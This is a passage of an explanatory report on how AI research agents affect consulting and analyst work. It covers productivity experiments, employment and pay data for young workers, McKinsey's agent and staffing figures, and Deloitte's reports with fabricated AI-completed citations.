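Checking agents' work can take a long time. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study that compared 48 workers with four kinds of agent on 16 tasks. The agents were far faster but did worse work, and automation could slow people down by 17.7% when the time spent checking results was included. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents took a median of seven to 12 minutes on audit documents that would take auditors an estimated two to 12 hours, but neither figure includes senior review or corrections.

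Managers also miss many errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and asked them to review documents with planted errors. The documents were identical, but some managers were told that they came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" or a human employee.

Labelling the work as coming from an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no significant difference on average. But the 23% of managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts caught 16% fewer errors with the "employee" label, about 37% of errors instead of 44%. They also held themselves less responsible and asked for further review more often. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because it comes from a subgroup in an early draft, but it is a good reason not to assume that a report is reliable because a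 human signed it.

Agents are still weak at some of what the person contributes, such as knowing what to promise and whom to ask. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated workplace passed 92.8% of technical checks but only 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with colleagues. However, the average agent outperformed professionals who did the same simulated jobs in every area except discretion, where it did no better.

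### Short tasks and whole projects

Participants in Merali's experiment worked for less than half an hour, and most of the BCG consultants finished within an hour and a half. A consulting project takes weeks and includes much work that AI doesn't speed up, so AI saves a smaller share of the time on the whole project than on the tested tasks, as it did for GDPval. The client may not get the report sooner if the team spends a week waiting for dental practice managers to return its calls.

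del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments but 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people do their normal jobs. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so even the typical gain is probably too high for complex projects.

Payment rules also affect workers' incentive to work faster. Merali paid participants per task, so those who worked faster earned more per minute. BCG judges its consultants on quality within an agreed deadline and gives no credit for finishing early. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that their results might not apply where workers are rewarded for speed. At a consultancy that bills by the hour, a faster analyst brings in less revenue unless the firm changes its prices or finds more work.

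However, short experiments may understate the gains, because participants have little time to learn the tool and nobody reorganises the work around it. Two of the robotics engineers' ten solutions met the company's programming standards on the first trial day, and five of eight did on the second, although the researchers had also redesigned the agent between the two days. A consultancy with months to adapt might have an agent draft studies of ten countries overnight and let analysts choose two to follow up with interviews. None of the experiments with consultants allowed that kind of change.

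Two newer trials are closer to ordinary work. Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered a trial with about 2,000 employees of a large company. Some use agents built with local knowledge, some use a centrally built agent, and some use Microsoft's standard Copilot. The tasks are still part of an experiment, which lasts only ten days, but it compares agents with ordinary AI tools inside a real firm. Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm, has started a randomised experiment on systematic literature reviews, in which its staff search for, assess and combine published studies. Research agents do very similar work, so the results should be more informative about it than another experiment on coming up with ideas for shoes.

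## Employment, hiring and pay in exposed occupations

An experiment can show that a consultant finishes a study in half the time, but the consultancy decides how to use the saved hours. It could employ fewer analysts, sell more studies or produce better ones. Economic theory gives some idea of when each is likely, and payroll and survey data now cover a long enough period for researchers to look for the effects.

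### Cheaper studies and the demand for them

In the research review *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) weighs the work that automation takes from people against the extra demand that lower costs create. In a consultancy, these two effects can affect different people.

In the earlier example, halving the analyst's 40 hours on the dental market study cuts its cost from €2,750 to €1,750, while the partner still spends three hours on it. If the firm passes on the whole saving and clients keep spending the same total amount, they buy 57% more studies. The firm then needs 57% more partner time but 21% less analyst time, because each study takes half as many analyst hours. To keep its analysts fully employed, it would have to sell twice as many studies after a 36% price cut. That is possible, because many small companies currently can't afford market studies, but it would be a large response to the price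 cut.

### Bottlenecks

Exposure scores add up tasks as if they were independent. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that task qualities multiply, so one poorly done task lowers the quality of the whole product. It also assumes that each worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that aren't automated.

BLS lists gathering information, interviewing staff, analysing data and developing solutions among a management analyst's duties. In an example with invented figures, an analyst spends ten hours of a 40-hour project on each. Ten hours on a duty gives a quality of 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and 20 hours gives 0.9. A perfect project is worth €10,000 to the client.

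| | Information | Data | Interviews | Solutions | Value of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | €2,401 |
| AI does two tasks at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | €3,969 |
| AI does two tasks at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | €6,561 |
| AI does two tasks at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | €1,296 |

In the second row the AI is no better than the analyst, but the project is worth 65% more because the analyst has twice as long for interviews and solutions. Automation also raises the value of doing those tasks well. Improving the interviews by 0.05 adds €172 to the project's value without AI, €221 in the second row and about €365 in the third. In the last row the AI's work is so poor that the analyst's extra effort can't make up for it.

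Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable. Employment could therefore change little for years and then change quickly, even if AI improves smoothly.

The argument depends on the firm leaving the saved time with the analyst. In the second row, the firm could instead keep the interviews and solutions at ten hours each, deliver the same €2,401 project, and save 20 hours of analyst time, worth €1,000. Using those hours to improve the project adds €1,568 of value, so keeping the analyst on it is worthwhile for the firm only if the client pays for at least 64% of the improvement. Clients often can't judge the quality of advice, so some firms would probably take the saving. Once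 AI can also do the interviews and solutions, the analyst will have no remaining tasks to concentrate on.

### Which tasks remain

Occupations with the same average exposure can differ in how that exposure is spread across tasks. Hampole and colleagues (2025) argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but that concentration in only a few tasks can counteract this. For example, a consultant whose desk research is fully exposed but whose interviews are not can spend more time on interviews, while a worker whose tasks are all half exposed has no less-exposed task to shift to.

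This would favour management analysts, who interview and observe people on site, over market research analysts. Market research analysts score 0.89 on the calibrated MIT index, so at most 11% of their time goes on tasks with no exposure.

Autor and Thompson (2025) focus on how much expertise the remaining tasks need. If AI takes over the simple tasks, fewer people can do the job that is left, so employment may fall while pay rises. An agent that formats slides and collects prices would have this effect on consultants. If AI takes over the expert tasks, pay may fall because more people can do what remains. An agent would have this effect on market research analysts if it designed the survey and ran the statistics, leaving them to check that the files are in order. The share of exposed tasks could be the same in both cases.

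History also suggests that jobs change before they disappear. Freund and Mann (2025) give the example of weavers, who kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived but switched to fixing mechanical faults and coordinating several looms. British workers' descriptions of their own jobs in surveys from 2017 and 2023–24 show no such change. Henseke and colleagues found that the average worker moved 4.5 percentile points up the exposure ranking between the surveys, but almost entirely because exposed occupations had grown. The mix of tasks within occupations was no more or less exposed than before. The later survey ended in mid-2024, before research agents went on sale.

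### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from ADP, a large US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β ratings and tracked employment by age until September 2025. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so equal cuts across a firm's staff would not be counted as an effect of AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, but there was no significant difference for older workers.

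Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since revised the paper with data up to June 2026, and 16% is no longer the main result. They found that the within-firm estimates were sensitive to how they processed the data, such as how they filled in missing occupation codes, and now emphasise a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

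Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% overall, so the records show no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Since 2022, young workers in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as it was for young people in other jobs.

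Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate automation from augmentation. Young workers' employment growth was 9.8% lower in occupations whose Claude use was one standard deviation more automated. Their growth did not differ significantly with augmentation, but workers over 40 had slightly higher growth in occupations with more augmentation. Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. A lot of a junior analyst's work relies on this kind of knowledge. But the relationship disappears after controlling for the share of graduates in the occupation, so it may have more to do with degrees than with AI.

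The timing fits research agents less well. The gap took 32 months to reach 15% in July 2025, then widened by four percentage points over the next 11 months, no faster than before, even though agents improved greatly in that time. Either firms are slow to adjust their hiring, which is quite likely, or something other than AI's abilities explains much of the trend.

### How much of the gap survives other explanations

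The table gives the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after controlling for other characteristics of the occupations. One column covers firms with records since 2018, and the other covers firms with records since 2021.

| Controls | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
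| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for degrees shrinks the gap by at least half. Of the four estimates in the last two rows, only −9.1 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only at the 10% level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control may remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the knowledge that universities teach. The larger estimates are better if they are right, and the smaller ones are better if the market for young graduates weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

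Nearly all research-heavy occupations are graduate jobs, so the comparison among graduate jobs is more useful for analysts. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, but the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than the less exposed. A high exposure score is therefore of little use for judging how an analyst's prospects compare with those of other graduates.

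ADP's customers are also larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the two-point gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference.

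Census Bureau records support the direction of the trend. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that more exposed industries employed and hired fewer early-career workers across most sectors. Job gains for young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with those for older workers in the same industries. It would be odd for AI to have caused so quick a drop, because the models of late 2022 could do little of an analyst's work and few firms had bought them.

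### Unemployment and job-finding

A fall in hiring might do little harm if young people find other work. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic therefore looked at unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of US households. They compared the 30% of workers who have no observed exposure with workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

The difference in unemployment between the two groups has risen slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the increase is indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point. It would easily detect a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but it could miss the loss of one job in 200.

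Unemployment is also a poor measure for recent graduates. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. Massenkoff and McCrory instead measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in each group of occupations. The rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, but the rate for the most exposed fell by about half a percentage point from 2024. Relative to unexposed occupations, the rate for the most exposed has averaged 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. They found no such fall for workers over 25.

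The 14% fall is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Some of these young people may have stayed in an existing job, taken a different one or gone back to university. Still, the result comes from an independent survey of the whole population, and it matches the ADP records in showing a fall in hiring that is limited to the youngest workers.

### Pay

If firms need less of a kind of work, pay for it could fall instead of employment. In the ADP records, base pay has changed at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the effects Autor and Thompson describe may be cancelling out, or that pay is slow to adjust. But base pay excludes bonuses, which are a large part of pay in consulting and banking, so this measure would not show a fall in bonuses.

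In Britain, Henseke and colleagues did find a change in the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations. They used Labour Force Survey data on 279,709 employees from 2017 to early 2026. From 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in an occupation at about the 81st percentile of exposure was 2.0% lower, relative to pay in one at about the 29th percentile, than in 2022. The result was similar whichever of the nine AI models rated exposure.

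The pay gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that AI lowered analysts' pay. Compared with 2022, the gap was 3.1% wider in 2017, the same in 2023, and narrower by 1.7% in 2024, 3.6% in 2025 and 4.5% in early 2026. Henseke and colleagues point out that a fall resuming in 2024 fits the spread of AI better than one starting on ChatGPT's release date would. However, anything that raised pay in manual jobs would also narrow the gap.

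### Falls that began before ChatGPT

In nearly all of this evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the time. According to Frank and Javadian Sabet, conditions in AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, and a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call the diagnosis in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* flawed for reasons like these.

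In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment in general but are not a good explanation for a fall concentrated among entry-level workers. Their later data support this argument, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates also makes almost no difference, as the table shows. But that control is weaker than it appears, because the sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may not accurately reflect how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies.

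In the payroll records, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below their 2018–2019 level, which the end of a hiring boom can't explain on its own.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home, which spread at about the same time as AI, explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise inexperienced staff remotely, and juniors learn more slowly when they don't sit near colleagues, so firms prefer people who already know the job.

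Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires from online CVs and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. For each occupation they measured exposure to AI, mostly with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and exposure to remote work, as the share of advertisements offering it. When they tested the two separately, both predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. An occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure had a junior share about five percentage points lower by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

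Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations, so the test depends on occupations where they differ. Lawyers rank higher on remote work than on AI, while receptionists rank higher on AI. Junior hiring fell more in occupations like law that rank higher on remote work. Lambert and Schindler also compared similar firms that did and didn't offer remote work in 2021 and 2022, and found that the firms that offered it hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards.

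Henseke and colleagues found that new online job advertisements in Britain also fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, by 8.4% for every 30 percentile points of exposure. They found a fall whichever of nine AI models rated exposure. But the fall had started earlier, and it disappeared when they controlled for the share of each occupation's workers who worked from home in 2021–22. With that control, the estimates showed a gain in advertisements since 2022 for exposed occupations using seven models' ratings and a very small loss using the other two, and the average was indistinguishable from zero.

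Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler, based on payroll data. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap in the payroll data only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, or from 19.3 to 18.5. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of hires who are young. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the data. They also define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use the level of the position and the worker's history.

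This kind of test may understate AI's effect, because when two causes overlap, the one that researchers measure more accurately tends to appear more important. Remote work is easy to measure from advertisements, while the MIT team found that the 2023 AI ratings were barely better than chance at identifying which desk tasks people use Claude for. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI ratings and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. That conclusion seems too confident for desk jobs, where the ratings are least accurate.

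Neither team's method can show much about management consultants, who rank at the top for both remote work and AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler also don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI. Their results concern the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, when few firms used agents.

*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), an essay by the economist David Deming in his newsletter, Forked Lightning, may be the best account of how remote work and AI fit together. Professional services firms used to hire graduates as an investment, giving them routine work while they learned to become managers. Remote work slowed that learning and left a digital trail of documents, messages and tickets that AI can use. AI then made the routine work cheaper to get elsewhere. Deming doubts that AI was the main cause at first, since only 5.4% of US firms had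 adopted it by early 2024.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a graduate's first two years cost a consultancy €150,000 in pay and senior staff's time. The graduate produces €110,000 of work in those years and is worth a further €50,000 to the firm later, so the firm gains €10,000 by hiring one. If either remote work adds €8,000 to the cost of training or AI cuts the value of the graduate's routine work by €8,000, the gain falls to €2,000. If both happen, the firm loses €6,000 per graduate and stops hiring. A regression could not meaningfully attribute the lost jobs to one change or the other in this case, because removing either would bring them back.

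Deming doesn't think AI is inherently biased against the young. If AI keeps improving, he expects the pressure to move up from junior staff to their managers.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of the shortfall in white-collar jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers say the gap comes from hires that firms never made rather than from job losses.

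White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall relative to the 2005–2019 trend is larger, about 1.5 million jobs, because it includes 800,000 jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. Those 800,000 depend entirely on the choice of trend, and the 2005–2019 period includes both the financial crisis and a long recovery.

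The count appears to use what Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, calls the white-collar core of the economy. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) defines this as finance, information, and professional and business services. These are sectors, so the count doesn't show which occupations are shrinking, such as whether a consultancy is cutting receptionists or analysts.

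Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has shrunk. Output per worker has therefore risen, as it would if AI were doing some of the work. But employment peaked in late 2022 or early 2023, well before AI could have replaced many people. Firms that hired too many staff during the pandemic could also have cut jobs without losing output. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

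Their job advertisement figures are more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it was almost unchanged. This fits the payroll evidence on young workers, although those industries probably also have the most remote work.

### Management, market research and financial analysts

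Software developers and customer service staff are the usual examples of young workers losing out to AI. Dropping all computer occupations leaves the ADP estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds essentially unchanged, so the trend extends to other desk jobs, likely including analyst jobs.

The most relevant figures are for the group of sectors that includes consultancies, banks and software companies. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations there fell behind that in the least exposed by 23 points in the ADP records and by 21 points in the American Community Survey. The two sources differ for the economy as a whole, mainly because of education, health and public administration, but their similar results here are good evidence that the gap among young office workers is real. The survey's margin of error is wide, from 7 to 35 points, and the figure combines analysts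 with programmers and clerks.

Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025, the senior share of new financial analyst hires had risen by about 5 percentage points relative to construction carpenters, and the share of advertisements asking for more than three years' experience had risen by about 3 points. They calculated these figures from the occupation's exposure to remote work rather than observing them directly among financial analysts, so any other occupation with the same exposure would get the same figures.

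Figures for consulting show a larger fall but are less reliable. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025), from a trade news site, reports that the entry-level share fell from 41% to 26% in consulting and from 35% to 22% in data jobs. The fall in consulting, 15 percentage points, is three times the change that Lambert and Schindler associate with a very large difference in exposure. Some of it could come from employers asking for more experience when they advertise the same jobs.

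Other data suggest that this kind of work is still growing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found, using household survey data, that management, business and financial occupations were among the fastest growing for young graduates between 2019 and 2026. But that period includes the hiring boom, so young graduates' employment in these occupations could still have fallen since 2022. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) reports that analysts are among the most exposed workers and that many such high-skill occupations, including accountants, are officially projected to grow until 2033, while data entry and payroll clerks decline. Those projections cover total employment, which can grow for a decade even if firms fill most vacancies with experienced people.

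## What consulting firms and their staff report

National statistics rarely separate consulting firms from other offices that employ mostly graduates. The firms give more detail about the agents they run, whom they hire and how they charge. But they also sell advice on AI, and many of their figures come from interviews with their own leaders, so outsiders can't check them.

### Counting agents

McKinsey has published the most detail. Bob Sternfels, who runs the firm, told Ignatius (2026) in *We Want to Make Ourselves Better* that its workforce of 60,000 consisted of 40,000 people and 20,000 AI agents. A year and a half earlier, he said, McKinsey had the same number of people but only 3,000 agents. He expects every employee to have at least one agent by about mid-2027. Briefly's *McKinsey's CEO breaks down how AI is reshaping its workforce* reports 25,000 agents and says they could match the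 number of people by the end of 2026.

Adding the number of agents to the number of people makes little sense, because an agent isn't a fixed amount of work. One agent might draft a hundred summaries a day while another has run once since March. A firm could also turn one agent into two by splitting an agent that estimates market sizes into one that searches and one that calculates.

Hours saved are more informative. Briefly also reports that AI saved McKinsey 1.5 million hours of search and synthesis in a year. Spread over 40,000 people, that is 37.5 hours each, or about one working week. If only half the staff do this kind of work, it is two weeks each. This saving is surprisingly small, given that research agents are best at search and synthesis. It has probably grown since, as agents have improved a lot.

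In December 2026, McKinsey sent 35,000 employees a personal summary of their AI use that year, according to IT之家's *麦肯锡为员工推出“2026年度AI报告”* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. The summary places each employee at one of four levels, from beginner to advanced user, and lists their favourite tools, their use of agents, and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they consumed. McKinsey intends it to help staff find new tools and skills. But employees who know their employer counts tokens may use AI when they don't need it, which would make usage a worse measure of how much AI helps.

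Other firms have mostly announced AI access or ambitions. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), but that figure doesn't show how many of them use it. IBM Consulting claims to have pulled ahead of its rivals in AI (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *IBM’s consulting chief warns AI will ‘implode’ unprepared rivals*). That claim could help IBM win clients, so it is weak evidence about any firm's agents.

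### Headcount and graduate hiring

McKinsey employed 45,000 people at its peak in 2022 and now employs about 40,000, according to Capital Brief's *McKinsey to slash thousands of jobs amid consulting slowdown*. The timing suggests that agents didn't cause the drop. If Sternfels is right that the firm already had 40,000 people in mid-2024, the whole drop happened when it had about 3,000 agents or fewer, and headcount then stayed level while the number of agents grew more than sixfold.

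Overhiring and weak demand are more likely causes of the job cuts. Quartz reports that McKinsey's revenue stalled after several years of heavy hiring, and that clients across the industry cut budgets and delayed projects. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*, blames a pandemic "sugar rush" that gave consultancies false hope of double-digit growth. Firms may attribute the cuts to AI because that looks better than admitting they hired too many people.

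Changes in the mix of staff are better evidence. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that McKinsey's client-facing staff have grown by a quarter and its internal support staff have shrunk by a quarter. Briefly says the output of the support work rose by 10%, which would mean that each remaining person produces 47% more (1.10 ÷ 0.75). IBTimes UK instead says productivity rose by 10%. If that means output per person, total output fell by 17.5% (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825), and McKinsey is doing less support work. Only Briefly's version suggests that AI has made up for the lost staff.

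The cuts McKinsey has linked to AI are in support functions. Outlook Business' *McKinsey Cuts 200 Global Tech Jobs* reports that the firm cut about 200 technology jobs, and that a spokesperson said it was using AI to make professional support more efficient. Lists of exposed occupations would suggest nearly the opposite, since most of them rank consultants high. However, a consultancy's support staff may include researchers who look things up for the consultants, and a research agent's work is closest to theirs.

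McKinsey's larger cuts are still only planned. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Bosses Plot Thousands of Job Cuts With Fees Under Fire* (2025) reported that leaders had discussed cutting about 10% of staff in departments that don't work directly with clients. Capital Brief reported that the firm would spread the cuts over 18 to 24 months and that it was too early to judge the net effect. The outcome may not be clear until late 2027.

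PwC's leaders have described graduate hiring in two different ways. In August, the head of the US firm said it was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). In October, the head of the UK firm said he expected the hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Both could be right, since they lead firms in different countries. But only the US statement describes hiring that has already happened, and a firm that needs good applicants has reason to sound hopeful.

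Firms are also changing what they ask of graduates and what they pay them. *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools* (Angelo, 2026) reports that McKinsey has asked some candidates to work with Lilli, its internal AI tool, in a final-round interview, based on details from CaseBasix, a company that coaches applicants. Candidates have to prompt the tool, review its output and turn it into a clear answer, which is roughly what an analyst with a research agent does. *AI重塑咨询* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, reports that Deloitte has revised its job grades and that leading consultancies have frozen graduates' starting pay. A pay freeze lets a firm respond to weaker demand for juniors without cutting jobs, so the effect could be invisible in headcount figures.

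### Fees and work that clients do themselves

Sternfels told Ignatius that about a third of McKinsey's revenue now comes from projects whose fees depend on the client's results. He hopes the share will pass half before he leaves the job. He says these fees align the firm's interests with its clients'. They also change what the firm gains from agents.

Suppose a consultancy charges €100 an hour for an analyst who takes 40 hours to do the dental software study, and an agent cuts that to 20. If the firm bills by the hour, its revenue from the study falls from €4,000 to €2,000. If it instead agreed a €4,000 fee that depends on the client's sales in the new country, it can still earn the full amount with half the hours. Outcome fees therefore give a consultancy a much stronger reason to use agents and keep teams small, but it may earn nothing from an excellent study that the client ignores.

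Clients want a share of the savings too. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes companies pressing Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) to cut costs. Consultancies have a reason to exaggerate what AI does for them when they sell AI advice, as is usually suspected, but they also have a reason to play it down when they negotiate fees, because a client who hears about 1.5 million saved hours will ask for a discount.

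Clients also do more of the work themselves. Sternfels said McKinsey would no longer consider doing some of the work he did as an associate 32 years ago, because clients can now do it. Most of those 32 years came before language models, so AI is at most speeding up an old trend.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey of organisations, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. The share of organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue above $1 billion, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Clients will probably be slower to replace consultants' advice than their code, because a company can test software it has built but has no similar test for a market study. Clients may also buy advice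 from AI developers. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving into advisory work.

### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte's 237-page report appeared in July 2025 and cost A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

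Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, was reading it when he came across a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field.

Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that a journalist sent it a list of errors on 22 August. The list included two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, which Deloitte had cited on six pages in total, and an article that also seemed not to exist. According to the journalist, Deloitte had also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Five days later, the department received a second query, about court cases.

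Deloitte told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks, summarising a court case and completing and formatting citations. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but complained that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors. Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

Deloitte considered the citations a publishing task, but using AI to fill in a missing title adds a factual claim. Staff who would have questioned an AI-written recommendation probably didn't think to question a footnote that AI had completed.

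The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. Its chief risk officer directed a review, and the firm reissued the report in late September with corrected references and the same recommendations. In a letter of apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted a full refund.

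Software could do much of the checking that failed here. A current agent could look up every cited book in a library catalogue in minutes and compare each article with the sentence that cites it, although a lawyer should still review the difficult cases. Liability is harder to transfer to software. Because the department had a contract with Deloitte, it could demand money and an apology from the firm without pursuing the company that made the model. Clients may therefore keep paying for a firm's name on reports that agents can write. This gives firms a reason to keep the partners who sign reports, but not necessarily the analysts who used to do the footnotes.

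This protection has limits, since Deloitte kept more than three quarters of the fee. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) reports that the firm allegedly cited several fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a Canadian provincial government's report on shortages of nurses and doctors. A watchdog said it had no power to investigate, and Deloitte had helped write the government's response to press questions, according to Brake (2026) in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.

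*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a third case, which came to light in October 2026. Western Australia asked for a refund on an A$166,000 study of merging three universities. Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. The study cited sources that don't exist and gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million, though it isn't clear whether AI caused the wrong sum. The state government lists the study as a 2025 document, so it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

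Three bad reports aren't enough to tell how often this happens, because big consultancies write thousands. But in all three cases, outsiders (an academic, a Reddit user and a local news site) exposed the errors, which neither Deloitte nor its clients had caught.

### Getting the client to act

Armstrong (2026), in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*, calls getting a company to carry out recommended changes "a contact sport that only humans can play". Suppose the consultants advise the dental software company to enter the new country and pay for it by closing an older product. The manager of that product would lose staff and budget, and can delay the plan for months by raising reasonable questions. Somebody has to learn what this manager would accept, get the chief executive to commit in front of the board, and come back every week until the plan is carried out, and a better spreadsheet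 doesn't do that work. Sternfels similarly says of AI that at least half of the secret to getting value from it is changing the organisation.

Consultancies have an interest in this argument too, because they sell organisational change. In *Agents, robots, and us*, McKinsey's Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate that existing technology, including both AI and robots, could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours, though they add that this isn't a forecast of job losses. They also estimate that the United States could gain about $2.9 trillion of economic value by 2030, provided that organisations redesign how they work.

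That condition describes the kind of project McKinsey would like to be hired for. Consultancies gain if clients believe both that AI can do a great deal and that they need help to benefit from it.

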